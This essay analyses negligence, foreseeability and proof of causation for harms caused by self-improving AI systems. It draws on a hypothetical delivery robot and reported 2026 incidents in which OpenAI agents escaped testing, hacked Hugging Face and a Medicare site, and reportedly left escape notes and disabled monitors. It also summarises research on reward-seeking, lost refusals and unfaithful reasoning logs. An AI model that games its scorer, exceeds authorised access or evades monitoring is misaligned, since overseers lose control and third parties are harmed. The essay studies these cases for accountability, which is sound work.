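| The robots will learn to pass people too closely, because near misses cost them nothing | Arguably, since the scoring rule shows the flaw |
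| A robot will injure someone by running into them | Yes |

If the law required the first kind of foresight, hardly any developer of a learning system could be negligent, and Matthias's conclusion that the maker is not responsible would hold legally as well as philosophically. If the third kind is enough, the developer cannot use the robots' learning as an excuse, and the remaining question is whether it took reasonable care.

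### Harm of the same kind

Courts in England and many other common-law countries ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. The rule comes from *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The Privy Council held that the company operating the ship did not have to pay for the fire damage, because the trial judge had found that the company could not reasonably have known that oil floating on water would burn.

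However, a defendant can be liable even if the harm happened in an unexpected way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

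The walker's case looks a lot like this one. A collision is the obvious danger of a delivery robot, and only its cause, 30 weeks of bad learning, was unexpected.

A developer's lawyer would prefer *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A lid fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a minute or two later a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of danger, so the worker lost. It is hard to see why an eruption differs in kind from a splash if an exploding lamp does not differ in kind from a burning one. Judges have some freedom in how they describe the harm, which matters more when a system keeps developing new ways to cause it.

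Suppose the robots had learned to trigger pedestrian crossings from a distance so that they never had to wait, and the resulting traffic delayed an ambulance and a patient died. A court could describe this as physical injury caused by a robot's behaviour in traffic, which is foreseeable, or as a medical death caused by a queue of cars, which probably isn't. The view that no one is to blame is much more convincing here than in the walker's case.

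Foreseeability also affects whether the developer was careless, because a company has to guard only against risks that it had reason to take seriously. The Privy Council returned to the Sydney fire in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), when the owners of two damaged ships sued. Their better evidence showed that the Wagon Mound's engineer should have known there was a small risk of fire. The court held that a reasonable person does not ignore a small risk of serious damage when it is easy to prevent, and this time the Wagon Mound's operator lost.

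Changing the robots' scoring rule would also have been easy, but the developer needed some reason to think of it. Knowing in general that robots can hit people is not enough to identify a particular precaution. Evidence about what training usually teaches can provide that reason.

### What training on scores teaches

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, examines whether training makes a model follow its grader (the automated process that scores its work) instead of the people it is supposed to serve. Ordinary tests cannot show this, because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

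The researchers therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leaders wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then got a coding job in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

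| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The late version also showed a much larger difference than the early one on a second task, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

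The honesty test extended an experiment by Højmark and colleagues on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Training made little difference when the documents set any two of those three against each other instead. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two, which the researchers could not explain.

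They also tested two models that another laboratory had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the other, it was 15 points compared with 2, so the size of the effect varies a great deal between models.

A developer that trains a model heavily on scores can therefore expect it to become more likely to pursue high scores, even against the developer's wishes, but cannot be sure what it will do on a given occasion. Even the late version kept its promise 13% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing.

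The finding is limited as evidence in court because the researchers planted false beliefs in models that had no safety training, and most of the tasks involved writing code. The finding also partly helps developers, because it explains how a company could run ordinary tests, see good results and suspect nothing. That excuse is weaker, at least for companies with the money and access they need, now that a method for detecting the problem exists.

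The robots' developer did not need such an elaborate experiment to foresee the problem, because engineers have known for years that learning systems exploit whatever a scoring rule leaves out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program from about ten years ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. A rule that records contact but ignores near misses has the same kind of gap, and a reasonable robotics engineer would probably have noticed it.

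### Systems that lose safe behaviour as they improve

Shao and colleagues, who measured the step-by-step decline in safety during self-training, also studied systems that improve without changes to their weights. Their coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved lessons from its attempts as notes. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the notes.

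| | Without the notes | With the notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Neither | 0% | 25.0% |

Nobody had fed the agent anything malicious. Its notes were about repairing software, and they still removed nearly half of its refusals.

A second experiment is closer to the delivery robots. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of 2025 repeated the kind of action that had received good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. A customer-service agent, for example, offered refunds to people who hadn't asked for them, because refunds had pleased earlier customers.

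The researchers wrote these cases to bring out the problem, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in real use. The decline in safety after self-training is harder to dismiss. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained on tasks the models themselves generated, and all of them became less safe. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and no longer avoided phishing websites.

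A developer that uses these methods can hardly claim it had no reason to test for safety again afterwards. But it could not have predicted from these results which harmful request the agent would accept, or which customer would get the refund. The results support a duty to retest, but give much less support for blaming a developer that retested and missed something unusual.

These are all laboratory results, though, and a court would also want to know what the company had noticed before the accident.

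### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their internal test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is the best-documented case so far of what a developer knew before its models did something nobody had told them to do.

In its own account, published on 26 August, OpenAI said that a form of complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The cheating included probing the limits of the tools the models had been given. It "was subsequently reinforced", meaning that training made it more likely, and OpenAI said this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

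OpenAI discovered the pattern after the incident, when it went back through its records using monitoring it had improved with what it learned from the incident. The discovery shows that OpenAI had the evidence, but not that anyone had seen it by June. A court would have to ask whether a reasonable laboratory would have looked for this pattern with the tools it had at the time.

The signs from May are more serious. Late that month, an internal team saw related conduct, including internet access that the test rules did not allow. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident over the agents' activity, dealt with the weaknesses it had found and let the tests resume. The leaders responsible for that response had not understood the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

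On the published facts, OpenAI's critics have a better argument than OpenAI, which could say that unauthorised internet access is very different from breaking into another company. The critics could answer that these tests measured hacking ability and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI uses for its public models. If agents under such a test have already escaped once, an intrusion somewhere seems a foreseeable kind of harm, even if nobody could have named Hugging Face as the victim.

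Not all outside experts foresaw the attack, however. One of the independent investigators wrote a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An outsider's surprise is useful evidence of what the field expected, but it is weaker evidence of what the company could have foreseen, because the company's own staff had seen warning signs in May.

Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, told Scientific American that the model was "just doing what it was optimized to do" (*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). He also called the episode an "unforeseen eventuality". The two remarks are consistent if the first is about the general tendency and the second is about the particular event.

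Most of what the public knows about May comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of the events between 7 and 13 July. This excludes the May signs and the 5 July decisions, which matter most for foreseeability.

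### The claims that followed

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states told OpenAI in a letter that it had been "on notice of the risks". They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on escaping OpenAI's restrictions, apparently for later versions of itself, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They asked OpenAI to preserve documents in 11 categories, including records of earlier intrusions and any staff concerns or recommendations about safeguards.

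The letter did not prove its allegations, but it asked for the right documents. A June memo warning that the tests were unsafe would be far better evidence of foresight than anything the company worked out in August. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama followed with a subpoena that month.

Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reported on 31 July that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to give the company $100 million worth of computing power. The two companies do not appear to have announced a settlement. If they settle privately, Hugging Face, which has the clearest loss, will not ask a court to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen that loss.

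On 30 September, Constantin (2026) described a lawsuit in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI said the suit was without merit.

California filed a larger case on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Its next paragraph alleges that the models "do not behave predictably".

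OpenAI's lawyers will no doubt quote those two passages side by side, but the passages conflict only if foreseeability means predicting the particular act. Someone who keeps an unpredictable dog can foresee a bite without knowing when or whom the dog will bite.

OpenAI's public reply has a similar weakness. A spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but in making it, OpenAI comes close to accepting that the whole industry knew about this kind of danger.

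Even if California wins, the case may not settle the law on injuries. The state alleges a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, and unfair business practices. It wants court-ordered changes, penalties and the surrender of profits, so a judge could rule on all of that without deciding what OpenAI would owe an injured person in negligence. (Whether existing law properly covers a system that its developer never released is a separate difficulty.)

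### Whose knowledge counts

OpenAI's May team and its July leaders knew different things, but a gap like this usually doesn't help a company in negligence law. American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work that matters to their duties, even if they never pass it on. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by ensuring that its engineers and managers seldom spoke to each other. The case is harder when no employee knew about a behaviour because the system learned it on its own.

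*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the leading decision on what a company knows when a program acts for it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off its supply of market prices. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

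Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 must have known it. No one at B2C2 was watching when the program made the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority chose the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set an extreme price for moments when market data ran out, but he had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, and B2C2 won the case.

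The majority's approach made sense because the program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Everything it did in April 2017 followed from instructions one person had written. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

*Quoine* was about a mistake in a contract, so it does not bind a court in an injury case, even in Singapore. Its reasoning is still an obvious starting point, but it fits the delivery robots badly. Nobody wrote an instruction about how much room to leave, so a court that examined what the programmer had in mind at launch would find a scoring rule and no thoughts about close passing. By week 30 the robots' behaviour also depended on thousands of trips that no programmer had seen. Extending the inquiry up to the accident, following the majority's approach,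 would help only if someone had learned about the close passing by then.

Lord Mance, one of the appeal judges, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. That test suits a self-improving system better because it doesn't depend on finding one person whose thoughts explain what the program did.

Under negligence law, a court can already judge the robots' developer by what reasonable checks would have shown, even though the developer never looked for near misses.

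Suppose that by week 20 one pass in 50 came within a hand's width of a walker. Nobody could have predicted which passes those would be, but someone who measured 100 passes would have had an 87% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If measuring cost little compared with the injuries it could prevent, a court could treat the developer as knowing what the measurements would probably have shown.

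This approach works less well for a general-purpose model, because no developer could measure everything it can do. The experiments described earlier indicate what to measure first, such as cheating under pressure and refusals after self-training.

### Using the system's own predictions

Some systems make predictions of their own, and a court could use these as evidence. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that after an accident a court should examine three features of an AI system as stand-ins for what it would look for in a person: the goals the system pursued for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They want to trace the system's behaviour back to the people who shaped it, not to make the system a legal person.

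Suppose the robot's log shows that it put the chance of touching the walker at 3% and went ahead. This would show that the danger was calculable from the information the robot had, but not that anyone at the developer could have acted on it, because the robot made the estimate a second before the collision. If the logs from earlier weeks contained 500 similar estimates, however, the developer could have read them, and they would be strong evidence of what the developer should have known.

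The Hugging Face incident is a real example. OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning its agents wrote as they worked, and in some of them an agent noted that its actions were probably unauthorised. OpenAI had software that checks such reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI could therefore have read the warnings, although the software it had in July may not have been as good as the August version.

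The proposal works less well when the record is unreliable. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and that its written reasoning often does not match its final action. Self-improvement could make this worse. If a robot completes more deliveries when its risk estimates are low, training could lower those estimates, and an accident would look unforeseeable from the log even as it became more likely.

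If courts treated a system's predictions as its developer's foresight, developers would also have a reason to build systems that predict less or keep shorter records. Courts could discourage this by treating the lack of any risk estimate as evidence of carelessness, at least for machines that operate near people. The proposal's third test, which concerns safety features, would allow that.

The same scholars, Mukherjee and Chang, make the proposal harder to defend in their paper on fluid agency. They argue that a modern system's behaviour depends on the path it has taken, and that human and machine contributions become impossible to separate. If so, it may not be possible to trace a prediction in week 30 to any person's choice in week 1. For injuries, the paper recommends replacing hard questions of causation with strict liability or no-fault schemes. Mukherjee and Chang present the use of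 predictions as a more conservative alternative, and a court could probably adopt it more easily without new legislation.

The robot's predictions seem most useful as one more record that a careful developer would have read. A court that automatically treated the developer as having foreseen whatever the robot predicted would be imposing something close to strict liability while calling it negligence.

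### What would settle the question

A higher court could resolve the legal part of the disagreement by deciding how broadly to define the kind of harm when a system finds its own way of causing it. A claim for damages by someone like the walker would be a better test than California's lawsuit. If the court followed *Hughes*, developers would seldom succeed in arguing that nobody could have foreseen what a system learned, but they often would if it followed *Doughty*.

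Establishing the facts about OpenAI depends on records from May to July of what the team wrote down, whom it told, and why the tests resumed. If managers ignored a clear warning, this would be an ordinary case of carelessness. The case would be much harder to decide if the team saw something odd and reasonably thought it trivial.

Hardly anyone collects the evidence needed to tell how often self-improving systems cause harm of a kind that nobody expected. Before each round of training, developers could list the bad habits they expect and how likely they think each one is. Someone independent could later compare the lists with what went wrong. If the lists included 36 of every 40 harmful habits, courts would have little reason to accept surprise as an excuse. If they included only ten of the 40, the view that no one is to blame would be much stronger than it looks now.

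Few developers are likely to list the dangers they foresee voluntarily, because if a company lists a danger and then does nothing about it, the list is strong evidence against the company. Regulators would probably have to require the lists.

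## Whether an injured person can prove what went wrong

Even if a court accepts that the developer should have expected its robots to hit someone, the walker must still prove whose system caused the injury, what was wrong with it or with how a company handled it, and that this fault caused the harm. In common-law countries, the walker must show that each of these claims is more likely than not to be true. The companies hold nearly all the evidence, and a system that trains itself can make that evidence harder to find and interpret.

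| What the walker must prove | With an ordinary machine | With a self-improving one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose system did it | A label or serial number identifies the maker and the model | The version that did the harm may have existed for a week, and perhaps nobody saved it |
| What was wrong | An expert inspects the brakes or reads the code | No line of code sets the passing distance, and the robots made their own training data |
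| That the fault caused the injury | An expert compares the faulty brakes with sound ones | The habit grew over many updates, so it is hard to say what one better decision would have changed |

### Finding out whose system it was

A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot can usually see whose name is on it, but someone harmed by a software agent may not know that anything has happened.

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible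 for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

Services Australia apparently did not know about the breach during the 83 days before that email, so it could hardly have brought a claim in that period. A system that retrains every five hours, like Cursor's, would go through almost 400 versions in that time.

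Even then, the government depended on OpenAI for much of what it knew. The company wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that its models had entered government websites without authorisation. That leaves little doubt about whose system it was, but only because OpenAI looked for the breach and reported it.

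The American task force's demand of 9 October for "immediate" disclosure addresses this problem. It followed a breach that Anthropic had disclosed, and the task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Eastland reports. Prompt disclosure would do more to identify the responsible company than any rule of evidence. But the demand does not specify when the duty to disclose begins. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. If developers only have to report what they have discovered, they have a reason not to look, so a useful rule would also set how often they must search their logs.

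For physical goods, Article 8(3) of the European Union's product liability directive gives some help to an injured person who cannot identify a liable company based in the Union. They can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The grocery chain uses the robots but does not sell them, so this rule would apply to whoever sold them to the chain. The three-year period for suing starts only when the walker knows, or should know, which company to sue.

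In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) suggests dividing the loss by market share if nobody can identify the maker. The idea comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a California case about cancers that women blamed on a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them claim from each major manufacturer in proportion to its share of sales. If three companies made unmarked delivery robots and had 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, they would owe the walker €200,000, €120,000 and €80,000.

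Courts have been reluctant to use this rule for other products, partly because it assumes the products are interchangeable. Lior thinks AI systems are similar enough, but that is doubtful for systems that keep learning, because two identical robots can behave quite differently after 30 weeks on different streets. A company whose robots had never learned to pass too close could fairly object to being held liable under the rule.

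### Inferring fault from the accident

Lior told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without looking at the car's data. English courts have reasoned this way since *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The passer-by couldn't say why it fell, but the court inferred fault because barrels do not normally fall from windows when people handle them carefully.

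The claimant must still show that this sort of accident rarely happens without carelessness and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it. The defendant can then respond with evidence that it took care.

A collision with a robot is weaker evidence of carelessness than running a red light, since a pedestrian can step sideways into a robot that is working properly. An accident also proves less about any one company when carelessness is rare in its industry. In the near-miss example, the weekly risk of injury is 1% without review and 0.1% with it. If half of all fleets go unreviewed, about 91% of injuries come from those fleets. If only one fleet in ten goes unreviewed, the figure is about 53%.

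For a hospital tool that misses a tumour, the inference is weaker still, because careful doctors and well-tested tools miss tumours too.

As another shortcut, Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from a product's intended design, and the maker is liable for it even if it took every care. This could work well where a developer bought a batch of mislabelled images. It does not fit the delivery robots, which trained on exactly the trips the developer intended, so the walker would have to challenge the design instead.

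### Linking the fault to the injury

Herbosch compares causation in AI cases with causation in medical malpractice, where nobody can be certain how a patient would have fared with better treatment. Courts often have to rely on probabilities in malpractice cases, and the walker could rely on them too. In the case with near-miss reports, review would have prevented nine injuries in ten, so it would probably have prevented this one.

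The same reasoning can defeat a good claim. Suppose the developer skipped a different precaution, a spot check costing €500 a week that would have cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%. Skipping it was negligent by Learned Hand's test, because the check would have prevented €1,600 of expected loss a week. But it would have prevented only 40% of injuries, so the walker could not show that it would probably have prevented this one. Nobody else the robots hit could show this either, so the developer would never pay damages for skipping the check.

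The UK taskforce discusses two exceptions that might help, one of which is material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that it applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, but no single contribution is necessary or sufficient to cause it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other using AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold.

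Suppose three plants each discharge 60% of the waste needed to reach the threshold. None could have reached it alone, but any two would have exceeded it, so each plant could say that its own waste made no difference. Material contribution prevents all three from escaping liability on that ground.

Shared training data could produce the same pattern. Suppose three grocery chains pooled data from their robots' trips, each carelessly failed to remove the close passes, and the data from any two chains was enough to teach the habit. The walker would still have to prove that each chain was careless and that its data contributed more than trivially to what the robots learned. An expert could test a chain's contribution by retraining the robots without its data, provided someone had kept the training data.

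The second exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) distinguishes it from material contribution. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not identify which exposure had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

The walker in the spot-check case could ask a court to extend this rule. The walker would still have to prove the breach and the increase in risk, and a judge might reply that *Fairchild* dealt with a limit of scientific knowledge, while the walker only has unfavourable odds. A company suing over a deleted database would have a further problem because, according to A&O Shearman, courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury.

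The Law Gazette reports that Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, thinks the gap in proving causation is more theoretical than real, although he accepts that the law may remain uncertain until courts decide cases. The spot-check example suggests he is too optimistic. Courts could close the gap, but only by extending an exception they have so far kept narrow.

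### Disclosure and presumptions in the European directive

A walker who sues the developer under the European directive gets considerably more help. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would matter a lot if the evidence were 30 weeks of sensor readings.

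Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but tells courts to presume part of the case in certain situations.

| What the walker has to establish | What the court then presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective |
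| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The fourth row would help the walker most, because a collision is the typical result of passing too close. The third row is less reliable, because the developer could argue that the robot did not malfunction, since it was doing what its training had rewarded.

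The rule in the fifth row was written with complex technology in mind, but how much it helps claimants depends on the country. German judges must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so having to show only that a defect is likely makes a claim much easier. Irish claimants already have to show only that something is more likely than not, so the rule may change little there.

Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that overwrites each week's version with the next can say that it has nothing to disclose. A court might reject that excuse, but the article has no express rule on what developers must keep.

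### What the evidence can reveal

Logs are good evidence of what a system did. OpenAI, for example, could tell Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. But logs are much weaker evidence of why a system acted, even when they include its written reasoning.

A log of a model's reasoning that doesn't mention a bad motive is poor evidence that there wasn't one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into test questions. Among cases where a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded a known way of cheating. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most of the settings their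 reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Højmark and colleagues warned in 2026 about the same mismatch between reasoning and action.

Interpretability researchers try to examine the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but the trace showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works on a simplified copy of the model. A defendant's expert could challenge the evidence on both grounds.

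*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging for claimants. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the way other models scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only question the model and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

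This comes close to testing the value of disclosure, since the fourth team was in much the same position as a claimant without a court order. But it involved one model with one planted fault, and the teams knew there was something to find. A real investigator might have to examine hundreds of versions without knowing whether any of them was at fault.

The walker needs less than this. An expert could load the week-30 version into a robot, measure how much room it leaves people, and compare it with the launch version. Reading the scoring rule would show that it did not penalise close passes. To test whether the rule caused them, the expert could retrain the launch version in simulation with a penalty added. A&O Shearman reports that the UK taskforce expects such experiments, including simulations with different inputs or safeguards, to help prove causation. These tests require the old versions,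 but not an explanation of what each part of the network does.

### Records that nobody kept

English courts may already be able to help a claimant when those versions are missing. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that a court could draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant had added to the uncertainty by failing to record or keep information. The walker would still need some evidence, such as near-miss reports from shop staff.

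The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability would go further by requiring developers to keep certain records for at least six years after releasing a frontier model. These would include logs of the model's behaviour, test results, incident reports and records of who had authority to override it. If a developer could not produce the records for the relevant period, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer.

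This assumption is called an adverse inference. The court could choose whether to make it, and it would apply only to the issue that the missing records concern. If a developer had lost its test results, the injured person might persuade the court that the testing was poor, but would still have to show that the model was defective and caused the harm.

The bill is an imperfect fit for self-improving systems. Its list of records leaves out saved versions of the model and the training data it generated, the records an expert would need most. It is also unclear whether the six years run from the first release or from each update. Keeping everything could be a burden, since a model that changed every five hours would go through about 10,500 versions in six years. A sensible compromise might be to keep the training data, a regular sample of versions, and any version involved in a reported incident.

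### The proposal that Europe withdrew

The directive's rules on evidence apply to claims about defective products, so they would not help the walker sue the grocery chain for negligence. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would also have helped with losses that product law leaves out, such as a business's losses or those of a job applicant whom an AI system rejected because of race.

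Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and presumed that a party who refused had breached its duty of care. A court could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. For this second presumption, the claimant would have had to establish the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output led to the damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, the second presumption would have applied only if the court thought it excessively difficult to prove that the fault caused the output.

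That presumption covered the link between a person's careless decision and what the system later did, which is the step that self-improvement makes hardest to prove. The walker would still have had to show that the chain was careless.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify European law and make the bloc more competitive, according to Stanciuc. In its work programme for that year, the Commission also explained that it foresaw no agreement on the text.

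On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split in the European Parliament over whether to bring back the withdrawn liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing them a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new act that also covers testing and development, the stage at which OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare site. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, already provides a full set of rules.

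The disagreement does not entirely follow party lines. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute listed Axel Voss, a centre-right German, among the members who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

Kokalari and Virkkunen have a reasonable case on safety, but the AI Act is not a substitute for a liability law. Regulators can use it to demand information and impose fines, but none of the money goes to the injured person. The Act could help a product claim indirectly, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. That presumption does not apply to a negligence claim against a company that only used the system.

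### What the walker could prove

The walker could probably prove the case against the developer under the European directive. The chain could say who supplied the robots, and a court could order disclosure of the scoring rule. Measurements could show that the robots passed close to people, and Article 10 would provide the causal link.

To collect the €300,000 that the developer cannot pay, the walker must show that the chain was careless, which depends on how long the close passing had been visible. The trip data and saved versions could settle this, but the developer holds them. The walker could obtain them through the product claim and, where national procedure allows, also use them against the chain. If the developer had deleted them, the walker would need witnesses who remembered earlier close passes. The doctrine of material contribution would add little, because it assumes the chain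 was careless, which the walker still has to prove.

The main legal doubt about Article 9 is whether a developer can avoid the presumption of defect by keeping no old versions of its system. A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice would resolve it. If developers can avoid the presumption this way, legislators would need to require them to keep old versions.

An experiment could show which records developers should have to keep. Researchers could give some self-training systems a faulty scoring rule and others a sound one, let them all learn for 30 weeks, and ask independent teams to identify the faulty ones. Some teams would get only the logs, while others would also get the training data and a saved copy of each system from every week. If the teams with full records nearly always succeeded and the others mostly failed, lawmakers would have good grounds for requiring developers to keep all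 these records. If even the teams with full records failed, better disclosure would not be enough, and the case would be stronger for rules that do not require the injured person to prove a fault.

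## Who controls the system before release and after it changes itself

Good evidence helps the walker only against a company that is legally responsible for the robots. Under European product law, that responsibility depends largely on who controls the system, which can change during the system's life. The robots' developer first trains and tests them itself, then sells them to the grocery chain and retrains them every week. Later, the chain might take over the retraining, or a stranger might download the underlying model and change it.

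### Internal training and testing

Suppose a prototype hits the walker during a trial, months before the developer sells any robots. Under the European Union's product liability directive, the developer has a complete defence if it proves that it neither placed the robot on the market nor put it into service. It hasn't placed the robot on the market, because that means supplying it for the first time. It is less clear whether the developer has put the robot into service, which Article 4 defines as the first commercial use in the Union of a product not yet placed on the market. Under the same article, a company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer, so the developer can't rely simply on never having sold the robot.

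The closest precedent is the European Court of Justice's *Veedfald* (2001), decided under the 1985 directive. Henning Veedfald was due to receive his brother's kidney at a Danish hospital. Staff flushed the kidney with a defective fluid made at another hospital with the same public owner. An artery became blocked, which made the kidney unusable. The owner claimed an exemption from liability because the fluid had never left its sphere of control. The Court held that this did not matter, because patients have to enter that sphere to be treated. It added that courts must interpret such exemptions strictly.

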